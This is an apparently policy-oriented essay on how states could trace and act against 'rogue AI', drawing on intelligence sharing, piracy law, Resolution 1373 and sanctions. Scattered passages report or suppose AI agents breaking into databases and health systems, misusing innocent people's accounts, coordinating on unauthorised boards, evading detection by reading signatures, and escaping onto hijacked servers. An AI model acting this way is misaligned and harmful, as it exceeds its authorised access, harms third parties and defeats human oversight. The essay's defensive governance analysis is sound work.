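The items that are easiest to share soon stop being useful. An AI can abandon a network address in minutes. Changing a single number in the model file changes its fingerprint, so a file that doesn't match could still be a copy of the AI, though a match would be good evidence that it is one. To look for matches, cloud companies would also have to search their customers' storage, which many customers encrypt.

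Sharing the model itself is rarely worth the risk, because each extra copy makes theft more likely and a government that receives one might want it as a weapon. Instead, the developer can let foreign experts test the model on the developer's computers, much as OpenAI let outside groups investigate the Hugging Face case.

Counterterrorism is a partly encouraging precedent, because intelligence services shared far more after 2001 than before. But Byman points out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had little ability to penetrate Western intelligence services, whereas China and Russia try aggressively to do so. A rogue AI that is good at hacking would be more like China and Russia. It could break into the least secure recipient's computers, read the behavioural signatures and change its behaviour. Governments should therefore share addresses widely and quickly, but share signatures only within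 a small group that has secure systems.

### Whether American and Chinese agencies could share any of it

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Chan notes that the two governments have already shared some information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Qi Haotian agrees and recommends starting with small technical exchanges so that officials can build trust through practice.

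Other contributors are more doubtful. Zheng Lefeng, who supports cooperation, acknowledges that political trust has eroded and that official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 produced no substantive results. Michael O'Hanlon likes Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against one another. An American agency would also have to consider that its Chinese counterpart is trying to penetrate it, and that a detailed report could show China how US networks detect intruders.

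All these essays are about people misusing AI. A rogue AI would be easier for a government to discuss because there may be no informant to protect, but harder because doing so would expose a failure by one of the country's leading companies and perhaps reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Rival governments sometimes warn each other of terrorist attacks. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for CIA information that helped Russia stop a bombing in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

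American and Chinese agencies could probably share addresses, hijacked accounts and model fingerprints through the incident channel that their leaders agreed to in September, but they are unlikely to share logs or models. Chinese agencies could also check a list of addresses against their own network records before deciding whether to believe the American ones.

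## Universal jurisdiction and the enemy of all mankind

A government that has traced a rogue AI still needs legal authority to act against it, or against the people who released or sheltered it. States addressed a similar problem with pirates through universal jurisdiction, which lets any state try a crime, even one it has no connection to. The traditional justification is that a pirate is *hostis humani generis*, an enemy of all mankind, who wrongs every state.

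### From Cicero to Blackstone

The idea of an enemy of all mankind comes from the Roman statesman Cicero, who called the pirate "the common enemy of all" in 44 BC. He was arguing that a Roman had to keep his promises even to a wartime enemy, but not to a pirate. Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, points out that this would be a poor rule in practice, since pirates who expected every promise to be a lie would have little reason to spare their hostages. Cicero did not explain what made pirates worse than robbers on land. Luban's best guess is that a highwayman defies one state's authority, while a pirate preys on every nation's ships and so defies every state.

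In the 14th century the Italian jurist Bartolus changed the phrase to "enemy of the human race". By the time Edward Coke used it in the 17th century, it was a standard description of pirates in English law. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that any state could punish pirates. Britain's Privy Council later credited him with the harsher view that a pirate loses his nationality, but according to Luban, Grotius never said so. William Blackstone reasoned in his 1760s commentaries on English law that a pirate has declared war on everyone, so "all mankind must declare war against him".

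Blackstone's wording leaves open whether a pirate is a criminal, who gets a trial, or a military enemy, whom soldiers may kill on sight. Modern treaty law treats pirates as criminals.

### What counts as piracy

The modern definition of piracy is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and much of that definition goes back to a draft that Harvard Law School published in 1932. Alcaide Fernández (2012), in *Hostes humani generis*, reports wide agreement that the Convention's piracy rules reflect customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the treaty.

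In its usual form, piracy is an illegal act of violence, detention or depredation (plunder) by the crew or passengers of a private ship. They must act for private ends, on the high seas, and against another ship or the people or property aboard it.

Lawyers disagree about what "private ends" means, as Hartmann explains in *When sabotage becomes piracy* (2026). Some think the phrase covers any act no state has authorised, while others think it excludes political acts. A US appeals court took the broader view in 2013, in a case against Sea Shepherd, an anti-whaling group whose activists had rammed Japanese ships and thrown containers of acid at them. On either view, an attack by a state's own agents is not piracy.

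The two-ship requirement excludes most hijackings by people already on board. In 1985 Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* as passengers seized it and killed an American. On the usual reading, this was not piracy. Hartmann argues that a separate clause, on places outside any state's jurisdiction, requires no second ship, so private saboteurs who cut an undersea cable could be pirates. But an arbitral tribunal in 2015 called the second ship an essential requirement, and Hartmann acknowledges that states have not adopted the wider reading.

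For piracy, most commentators treat the high seas as beginning where a country's territorial sea ends, at most 12 nautical miles from the coast. Within the territorial sea, an attack that would otherwise be piracy is armed robbery, and only the coastal state may police it.

On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of only its flag state, the country where its owner registered it. A foreign warship may board it on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading or a few other things. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state owes compensation. Any state may seize a pirate ship and its cargo, arrest the people aboard and try them. The seizing state's courts also decide what happens to the ship and cargo, subject to the rights of third parties who acted in good faith. For slave ships, by contrast, the Convention leaves punishment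 to the flag state.

A ship without nationality has no flag state to object. Any warship may board it, but the Convention does not specify what the boarding state may do next. The United States prosecutes foreign drug smugglers it catches on such ships, though some lawyers argue that a state needs a further connection to the crime.

### Slave traders, Eichmann and torturers

In the 19th century Britain and the United States extended the pirate label to slave traders, mainly for a practical reason. In 1817 a British court had ruled that the Royal Navy had no right to search a French slave ship in peacetime, however evil its business. Congress declared slave trading to be piracy in 1820, and Britain signed several treaties that did the same, but it still needed other governments' consent to search their ships. By 1882, according to Alcaide Fernández, more than fifty bilateral agreements allowed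 such searches.

In 1961 Israel's attorney-general compared Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, to a pirate. Israel had not existed when the crimes were committed in Europe, but the court accepted the comparison as a ground for trying him. Israel's right to try Eichmann did not allow it to seize him abroad, and the UN Security Council had called on Israel to make reparation to Argentina, where Israeli agents had kidnapped him.

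In 1980, a US court ruled on a suit by the family of a young Paraguayan against the police officer who had tortured him to death. The court declared that the torturer had become, "like the pirate and slave trader before him", an enemy of all mankind. The case was civil, so the officer faced damages rather than prison.

In the *Arrest Warrant* case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that foreign courts may not prosecute a serving foreign minister. Belgium had violated this immunity in 2000, when a judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. The Court did not decide whether Belgium could otherwise have claimed universal jurisdiction, and the judges who discussed the question disagreed. The Court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, wrote that piracy was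 the only true case of universal jurisdiction in international law. Belgium narrowed its universal jurisdiction law in 2003, after complaints against foreign leaders, including Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon, had caused diplomatic trouble.

### How often states have used it

The law professor Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art counted 1,158 reported pirate attacks in international waters between 1998 and 2009. Only 17 of them, about 1.5 per cent, led to a prosecution under universal jurisdiction. The rate rose from 0.5 per cent before 2008 to 3.2 per cent in 2008 and 2009, when foreign navies were patrolling off Somalia. Kenya brought 13 of the cases, China two, and India and Yemen one each.

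These figures leave out trials by states with an ordinary connection to the attack, such as the ship's flag state. They also include many failed attacks in which nobody caught the pirates. Still, older Interpol figures suggest that police worldwide solved about 41 per cent of robberies, so a pirate had much less to fear from universal jurisdiction than a street robber had from the local police.

A case in India shows how hard these trials can be even after an arrest. In November 1999 the Indian navy captured a group of Indonesians who had hijacked the *Alondra Rainbow*, a Japanese-owned ship registered in Panama. A court in Mumbai sentenced 15 men to seven years in prison in 2003. They won their appeal two years later. By then, the ship's captain was refusing to identify them in court.

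Trials rose sharply once warships were catching pirates regularly. Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, found that 23 states had prosecuted 1,248 suspects in the ten years from 2006. Thirteen states that had sent warships tried 22 per cent of the suspects, in cases where pirates had harmed those states' ships, citizens or companies. Ten states in the region tried the rest. About a third of all suspects were tried in Somalia, their home country, which had jurisdiction over them anyway. The other regional states either had a close connection to the attack or were acting for a navy's government in return for money and other benefits.

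Garrod concludes that true universal jurisdiction does not exist in customary law, and prefers the term "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction". Kontorovich (2019), in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, reviewed almost all the known cases of the past two centuries and similarly found that the prosecuting state had a direct interest in the crime in the great majority of them. For example, many shipping companies register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, so when pirates attack, the company's home government cannot claim jurisdiction based on the ship's flag, but it can still prosecute under universal jurisdiction. In *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* (2004), Kontorovich describes the old piracy rule as a shortcut for cases where ordinary jurisdiction "probably existed but would be difficult to prove".

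Both scholars are convincing about why states prosecute, but Garrod goes too far in claiming that the doctrine does not exist. Kenya tried Somalis whom a foreign navy had caught attacking a foreign ship. The payment Kenya received gave it a motive, but its courts still needed a legal basis for the trial. If the law had required Kenya to have its own connection to the attack, the navy's government could not have handed the suspects over for trial there.

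### Whether piracy is a good precedent

In *The Piracy Analogy* (2003), Kontorovich objected to using piracy as the basis for modern universal jurisdiction over crimes such as torture and genocide. For centuries, governments licensed private captains, known as privateers, to rob enemy ships in wartime. Pirates did the same thing without a licence, so states cannot have considered the robbery uniquely evil. He argued that every state could try pirates because they operated outside any state's territory, which torturers do not. Tamsin Paige's article *Piracy and universal jurisdiction* also denies that universal jurisdiction over piracy depends on how heinous the crime is.

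Luban replies that governments can authorise evil acts, so the licences are weaker evidence than Kontorovich thinks. If the pirate's special offence was contempt for state authority, a licence would have removed the offence. This argument depends on Luban's guess about what Cicero and later lawyers meant.

Luban thinks modern enemies of humanity have more in common with the tyrants whom Cicero also condemned than with pirates. Other states may need to try a murderous ruler because the ruler's own courts cannot. This is a better basis than piracy for trying torturers and war criminals, but it doesn't help much with AI, because most rogue AIs would be running in countries whose courts and police work normally.

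### Schmitt's warning

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, warned that anyone who claims to fight for humanity denies the enemy "the quality of being human", so war against that enemy could become extremely inhumane. Luban takes the warning seriously despite its author. The Jacobins, the radicals of the French Revolution, used the phrase "enemy of humanity" against their opponents, and in March 1793 they decreed that counterrevolutionaries were outlaws whom the state could execute without trial.

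The philosopher Antony Duff thinks the law should drop the phrase "enemy of all mankind". In his theory, a trial is a way for a community to call one of its members to account. An enemy of all humanity belongs to no community, so others could only kill or confine the person. Luban answers that the accused is still a member of humanity and must answer to it for that reason. He accepts the label if it leads to a fair trial and humane punishment, and if governments use violence only when they cannot make an arrest.

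Luban's version works well in a courtroom, where a judge can enforce the limits. It offers less protection when politicians use the label without intending a trial, as the Jacobins did.

Declaring a rogue AI an enemy of all mankind would mostly endanger bystanders. Deleting a program is not the cruelty that Schmitt feared, but a government that had made this declaration might feel entitled to bomb a foreign data centre, where people work and on which hospitals may depend. The label would not make the attack legal, since the UN Charter bans force on another state's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Luban's main safeguard is a trial, which an AI cannot have, so governments would need direct limits on the methods they use against it.

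### Every server is in some state's territory

A rogue AI, such as one that disables a foreign hospital, would not meet most of the definition of a pirate.

| Element of piracy | The AI that disables a hospital |
|---|---|
| Violence, detention or depredation | Probably, if it damages property or endangers patients |
| Private ends | Yes, if this only means that no state authorised the attack |
| By the crew or passengers of a private ship | No |
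| Against another ship | No |
| On the high seas | No |

Governments could write a new definition, but the last row reflects a real difference between piracy and rogue AI. No state is sovereign over the high seas, so without universal jurisdiction some pirates might fall outside the reach of every court. If a US company's AI in an Irish data centre disables a Kenyan hospital, all three countries could already claim jurisdiction, and giving the same right to 190 others would add little.

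On the high seas, any state may board a pirate ship and arrest the pirates, as well as try them. On land, the right to try someone does not include a right to arrest them in another country, as Israel found after capturing Eichmann in Argentina. So if a rogue AI were running on a machine in Ireland, Kenya would still need Ireland's consent to have it switched off. The gap in the law on rogue AI is mainly in enforcement.

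There are a few exceptions. If an AI were running on computers aboard an unregistered ship, any warship could board the ship. A satellite is also outside any country's territory, but the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. In a country without a working government, there might be nobody to ask for help.

The slave-trade treaties are a better model than the piracy rule for most cases, because they dealt with enforcement. Governments agreed in advance to let foreign warships search their merchant ships. Governments today could make similar agreements about data centres, allowing a partner's investigators to inspect a machine or require its owner to disconnect it. But the network of slave-trade treaties took most of the nineteenth century to build, even though Britain had begun pressing for international action by 1822. States are also likely to guard their data centres more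 closely than their merchant ships.

The shortcut Kontorovich describes could also be useful. An AI might attack through hijacked computers in a dozen countries, leaving prosecutors unable to prove where the attack started. If they caught someone who had knowingly helped the AI, a rule like the one for piracy would let them prosecute without that proof.

### An offence without an offender

A crime normally requires a guilty mind, and the law of piracy assumes one. It requires pirates to act for private ends, and the Convention defines a pirate ship by what the people controlling it intend to do. According to Hartmann, the Institute of International Law, a body of scholars, has concluded that the "crew" of an uncrewed craft can include its remote operators. That helps apply the law when an operator orders an attack, but by definition nobody orders a rogue AI to attack.

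The AI itself may not be capable of guilt. Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during what it had been told was an exercise, which does not seem to show contempt for the authority of states. Luban's defence of trials also depends on the accused belonging to the human community, which an AI does not.

Some older uses of the label depend less on the offender's state of mind. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel applied it to professional poisoners, assassins and arsonists, because their habitual crimes "violate all public security". An AI that kept breaking into hospitals could threaten public security similarly. But a virus does too, and governments eradicated smallpox without applying the label to it.

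### Seizing the ship

Maritime law also allows a court to proceed against a ship instead of its owner or crew. In 1840 the captain of the *Malek Adhel*, an American ship sailing from New York to Mexico, began attacking other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the ship in 1844, but the owners got their cargo back. Justice Joseph Story explained that the law could treat the vessel as the offender whatever its owners had done. The Court had already ruled that the government could take a ship without first convicting anyone.

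The law on seizing pirate ships fits rogue AI better than the law on pirates themselves. A court could order the seizure of every copy of the AI within its reach without deciding whether the AI, or anyone else, was guilty. The developer and the owner of the computers could object in court. Other customers would get their data back, as the ship's owners got back their cargo. The Convention makes a state liable if it seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy without adequate grounds, and a similar rule could protect a data centre from a mistaken seizure.

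The *Malek Adhel* had a guilty captain. Ordinary maritime claims come closer to a case with no guilty person, because courts can hold a ship after a collision or over an unpaid bill. But they do this to secure payment, while the purpose of seizing an AI would be to stop it.

Seizing property can be unfair to innocent owners. In 1996 the Supreme Court let Michigan keep a car that a woman owned jointly with her husband, who had used it to meet a prostitute without her knowledge. A cloud company could lose far more expensive equipment in the same way. A court should therefore normally order the AI removed and leave the computers with their owner.

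Seizing a pirate ship ends its attacks, but seizing one copy of an AI may leave others running abroad, where the seizure order has no force. Each country hosting a copy would need a court or official able to issue its own order, preferably within hours.

### Who could be tried

Governments could remove an AI and still prosecute people who had knowingly helped it. The Convention's definition of piracy covers anyone who voluntarily takes part in operating a ship while knowing the facts that make it a pirate ship, and anyone who incites piracy or intentionally facilitates it. In 2013 a US appeals court upheld life sentences for Mohammad Shibin, who had negotiated ransoms for Somali pirates but had not taken part in the attacks at sea. One of the ships attacked was a German-owned tanker with no American connection.

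The table shows how similar rules might apply to people connected with a rogue AI.

| Person | Could face trial | Probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released the AI knowing that it would attack others | Lost control of it through carelessness |
| Data-centre owner | Kept it running after learning what it was | Did not know that it was there |
| Person who rents servers or passes identity checks for it | Knew that they were helping a rogue AI | Thought that they were working for a human |
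| Foreign minister who shelters it | Perhaps after leaving office | Is still in office |

A careless developer could still face fines or lawsuits at home, as OpenAI does in California. This limit seems reasonable, because the threat of prison in any country would give engineers even more reason to hide an honest mistake.

Most data-centre owners would have no idea that a rogue AI was among their customers' programs. Once a government had sent them convincing evidence, they could no longer claim ignorance, so a warning could determine whether they were guilty. Governments would need a reliable way to deliver these warnings, and owners would need a way to verify them.

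No treaty yet makes it an international crime to help a rogue AI, so prosecutors would have to rely on national laws against hacking and similar offences. A treaty could improve on the piracy rule, which permits states to prosecute but does not oblige them to. Garrod points out that treaties on several other international crimes require a state either to try a suspect or to extradite them. If a treaty on rogue AI did the same, people who helped one could not find refuge in any member country. Each member would first have to make such help a crime under its own law, or its prosecutors could face the same problem as those in Manila, who had to drop the ILOVEYOU case because no national law covered the conduct.

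## Security Council duties on every state after 11 September 2001

A treaty on rogue AI would bind only the governments that joined it, and they might take years to do so. The UN Security Council can act faster, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it give orders that every UN member must obey once it has found a threat to international peace. It used this power against terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

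### What Resolution 1373 ordered

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on the evening of 28 September, in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. All 15 members voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

The Council's earlier orders had each concerned a particular conflict. In the 1990s, for example, it drew a border between Iraq and Kuwait and set up a war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, identifies Resolution 1373 as the point where the Council began creating general duties. The resolution names no country and has no end date. It orders every state to:

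- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts
- freeze the assets of people who commit or assist such acts, without delay
- forbid anyone on its territory to supply them with money or financial services
- deny safe haven to people who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts
- take steps to prevent attacks, including by giving other states early warning
- bring offenders to justice and help other states' investigators obtain evidence

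These duties are binding because the Council "decides" in the resolution that states shall carry them out. It only "calls upon" states to exchange operational information faster and to join the existing terrorism treaties.

The Security Council took many of its rules on terrorist financing from a 1999 treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. Only four states had joined the treaty by September 2001, so it was not yet in force. The Council made the treaty's central duties binding on all 189 UN members at once, but left out its definition of a terrorist act and its guarantee of fair treatment for the accused.

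### Reports and visits

Resolution 1373 also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all 15 Council members sit, and called on every state to report to it within 90 days. In April 2002, well after that deadline, the Committee's chairman told the Council that 50 states had not reported. A year later the Committee had received 343 reports and sent back 243 letters with detailed questions, according to a later briefing to the Council. All 191 UN members had filed a first report by the end of September 2003, but 48 were late with later reports, according to the record of the Security Council's *4845th meeting* (2003).

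The Committee first checked whether a state had suitable laws, then whether it enforced them. Enforcement is much harder to check by letter, because each government describes its own performance. In 2004 the Council gave the Committee a permanent staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. Since 2005 its teams have visited more than 100 countries to question police, border officials and bank supervisors. The teams need a government's consent to visit, and the Committee cannot impose sanctions on a state that ignores their advice.

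### The list of names

Resolution 1373 does not name any terrorists, so each government decides whose assets to freeze. The Council also has its own list of sanctions targets, which grew out of Resolution 1267 of October 1999. That resolution imposed sanctions on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden. The Council later extended the sanctions to bin Laden and al-Qaeda, and in January 2002 it dropped the requirement of a link to Afghanistan.

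Adding a person or group to such a list is called designation. Every state must freeze the assets of those listed, refuse them entry and stop anyone supplying them with weapons. Any government can propose a name, and a committee of all 15 Council members adds it if none of them objects within ten working days. The list now covers al-Qaeda and the Islamic State and includes about 250 people and 90 organisations. The Taliban have been on a separate list since 2011.

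A shared list lets banks in Kenya and Singapore block the same customer without asking their governments who is a terrorist. *An Action Agenda for Enhancing the United Nations Program on Counter-Terrorism* (2004), an early evaluation, describes a lack of coordination between the bodies behind the two resolutions.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The strongest pressure on governments came from outside the UN, from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries had set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. In October 2001 it added standards on terrorist financing, and more than 200 countries and territories have since promised to follow its rules. Experts from other countries inspect each one in turn. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" for increased monitoring, and a few countries, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a harsher blacklist.

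The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors treat a listed country as a risk. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. While Pakistan was on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, it tightened its laws, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Saeed had lived openly in Pakistan for years while on the UN's list.

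Banks have also responded by dropping customers who are expensive to check. Charities working in war zones and companies that send migrants' earnings home have lost accounts this way, often without any evidence against them.

### Resolution 1540

The Council used the same method in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. Resolution 1540 orders every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export.

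This time the Council consulted other governments for weeks and held a public debate before voting. The Council's president called the planned resolution the first major step towards having the Council "legislate for the rest of the United Nations' membership", according to *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005).

States were slower to report than they had been under Resolution 1373. UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted* reported that 67 states had not yet filed a first report. More than 180 states have now filed one. Building secure stores and export controls costs more than passing a law against financing terrorism, and in 2004 many governments did not see smuggled weapons materials as their problem.

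### What changed after 2001

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| States that had joined all 12 UN terrorism treaties | 2 in September 2001 | 37 in June 2003 |
| States that had joined the financing convention | 4 in September 2001 | About 190 today |
| Assets frozen worldwide | About $112 million in the first three months after the attacks | About $10 million more in the next eight months |

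The figures for all 12 treaties come from the Committee chairman's briefing in the UN Security Council's *4792nd meeting* (2003). The rise was unusually rapid, but the resolution was not its only cause. The attacks had frightened governments, and the United States was pressing them to act. Nobody can say how many would have joined the treaties without an order from the Council.

Passing laws was also easier than enforcing them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but it judged far fewer to be effective in practice.

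The asset figures are harder still to interpret. A UN monitoring group reported them in 2002, and the sharp drop could mean that governments had already found most of the money or that terrorists had learned to hide it. Many later attacks needed very little money. The bombers who killed 52 people in London in July 2005 spent less than £8,000, according to the British government's account, and apparently raised it themselves. The US commission on the 2001 attacks compared starving terrorists of money to draining the ocean to catch one kind of fish. It considered financial records more useful for finding terrorists than for cutting off their money, and finding them is the purpose of the SWIFT programme.

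### Crimes without a definition

Resolution 1373 requires every state to punish terrorism severely but does not define terrorism. That omission made a unanimous vote easier, because Russia and China could each apply the resolution to their own opponents. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya, and China was suppressing separatists in Xinjiang.

Other governments could do the same. According to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, an article critical of the Council, Resolution 1373 played a substantial part in India's debate over its anti-terrorism laws. India's parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in 2002. That July, police used it to arrest Vaiko, an opposition politician who had made a speech supporting Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. He spent 19 months in jail. A new government repealed the act in 2004.

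At first the Counter-Terrorism Committee left human rights to other UN bodies. In January 2003 the Council declared that counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law, and the Committee's expert staff later included human rights specialists. In 2004 the Council described the kinds of violence it meant by terrorism, but did not bind states to a single definition.

A more basic objection is that the Council was never meant to be a legislature. Talmon quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had, for the first time, made law for the rest of the world. The Council's fifteen members had written rules for 189 states, and no parliament had debated them first. Repealing the rules would take another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

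Talmon accepts that the Council can legislate to counter a threat to peace, within limits such as proportionality. This seems right for emergencies, when a treaty would come too late, but relying on an emergency to justify such laws is also a reason to give them an expiry date.

### Kadi and the right to an answer

In October 2001 the UN listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and no court could review the UN's decision. Kadi sued in the EU's courts.

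In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour. The court had no authority over the UN, so it reviewed the EU regulation that had frozen his assets. It held that a Security Council order did not excuse the EU from respecting fundamental rights. The EU had denied Kadi a hearing and effective judicial review, and had unjustifiably restricted his right to property. EU governments now risked having to choose between obeying a UN order and obeying their own highest court.

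The EU sent Kadi a summary of the allegations and kept his assets frozen. He won again in 2013 because the EU had produced no evidence for any of the allegations. Governments often rely on secret intelligence when they propose names for the sanctions list. Under originator control, the government that supplied the intelligence decides who else may see it, which can stop other states from showing it to a judge.

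The Council responded to these challenges by creating an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009. Anyone on the al-Qaeda list can ask the Ombudsperson to review their case. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Dozens of people and organisations have come off the list this way, including Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after he was listed.

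### A resolution on rogue AI

A similar resolution on rogue AI would first have to define the term, or a government could call any foreign chatbot a rogue AI and order companies to cut it off. The resolution could then impose five duties.

| Duty on every state | Basis in the terrorism resolution | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make data centres and cloud companies stop supplying computing power to a rogue AI | Ban on financial services | Hijacked computers whose owners notice nothing |
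| Freeze money that the AI controls and block payments to it | Asset freeze | Cryptocurrency that no company holds, or an AI that steals what it needs |
| Close websites, storage and message boards that the AI uses | Denial of safe haven | Services in a state that refuses to act |
| Make developers and providers preserve logs | None | Records that a company deleted before the alert |
| Warn threatened states and help their investigators | Early warning and legal assistance | Evidence that would reveal secrets or embarrass a leading company |

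The duties to warn and to preserve logs would have been the most useful in 2026. OpenAI could switch off the agents that entered the Medicare and Hugging Face systems, so a worldwide ban on supplying them with computing power would have added little. Australia needed a warning, but the US government could not give one without a report from OpenAI. The resolution would therefore also have to require states to pass reporting laws.

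The three duties to deny resources would matter if nobody controlled the AI. Denying it computing power looks the most promising, because the most capable models need specialised chips and relatively few companies own large numbers of them. If those companies complied, an escaped AI might survive on scattered machines but would struggle to run thousands of copies. Freezing its money would be less effective, because that could stop it from renting servers through ordinary accounts but not from breaking into servers. Message boards would be the easiest resource for the AI to replace. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

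Resolution 1373 requires states to criminalize funding terrorism only when the funder intends or knows how the money will be used, but its ban on providing money and services has no such condition. A cloud company could unknowingly break a similar ban on serving rogue AI, so its duty should start when it receives a credible warning. An asset freeze would also have to cover funds that an AI controls, because Resolution 1373 refers to the assets of "persons" and "entities", and an AI might not legally own anything.

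Resolution 1540 requires states to secure dangerous materials against theft. A similar rule for AI could also require states to make developers guard their most capable models and account for every copy. Inspectors could check compliance while a company still controls the models.

A body like the FATF could then rate each country's controls on data centres. A poor rating would hurt countries that want large data centres, because they usually need foreign investors and chips. It might also lead cloud companies to drop small customers in poor countries, as banks have done.

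### What a sanctions list could name

A sanctions list would work poorly against an AI, because an altered copy would no longer match the original's digital fingerprint and could use any name. The US Treasury ran into a related problem in August 2022, when it designated Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Parts of the service were automatic programs that nobody could alter. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block these programs as property, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

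Governments can sanction what an AI uses, such as cryptocurrency wallets and hosting companies. The US Treasury has listed wallet addresses in its sanctions since 2018. Exchanges refuse to deal with a listed wallet, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze the funds in it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had rented servers to ransomware gangs. Such a company has more to lose than an AI does, because it has an owner, a bank account and a reputation.

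The UN's listing procedure is too slow to block an AI's wallets, because committee members have ten working days to object to a name and an AI could create a new wallet in less than a second. National authorities should therefore block wallets and accounts themselves and share the details immediately. A UN committee could list hosting companies that keep serving a rogue AI after several warnings.

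Blocking accounts quickly would also produce mistakes, especially because OpenAI's agents used accounts belonging to innocent people. An account holder should be able to get a human review within a day or two, because a hospital that lost its cloud account by mistake could not wait for an Ombudsperson.

### Whether the Council would act

Before using Chapter VII, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Aware but Unwired*, a report by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, says the Council's thinking on how AI fits this test is underdeveloped. The Council has already applied the test to a danger that no person created, when it declared the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace in September 2014, though it did not impose binding duties like those in Resolution 1373. A rogue AI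 that shut down hospitals in several countries could qualify on the same reasoning, but the Medicare breach almost certainly would not.

The Security Council began holding formal meetings on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its meeting on 23 September 2026, which France called, was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said of that summer's agents, "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

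Several speakers proposed measures that a resolution might contain. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and Hugging Face's Clement Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

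The permanent members disagreed much more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs that force countries to take sides. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Britain and France favoured common rules.

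At another Council debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but the Council has still not ordered states to do anything about rogue AI. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a non-binding draft on the UN's role in AI discussions by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected to it (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

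The Council also agrees less often than it did in 2001. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American-backed resolution on monitoring sanctions against Iran, as Euronews reported in *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). Agreeing has become difficult even on terrorism. The statement members prepared for the 25th anniversary of the attacks was their first on terrorism in five years and followed tense talks, partly over its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

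The United States wrote the first draft of Resolution 1373 while in shock from the 2001 attacks. The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and the companies that caused them are based in the United States. A similar resolution on AI would require it to restrain its own industry, so at present it is at least as likely as Russia or China to use its veto. A disaster on American soil might change its position within days.

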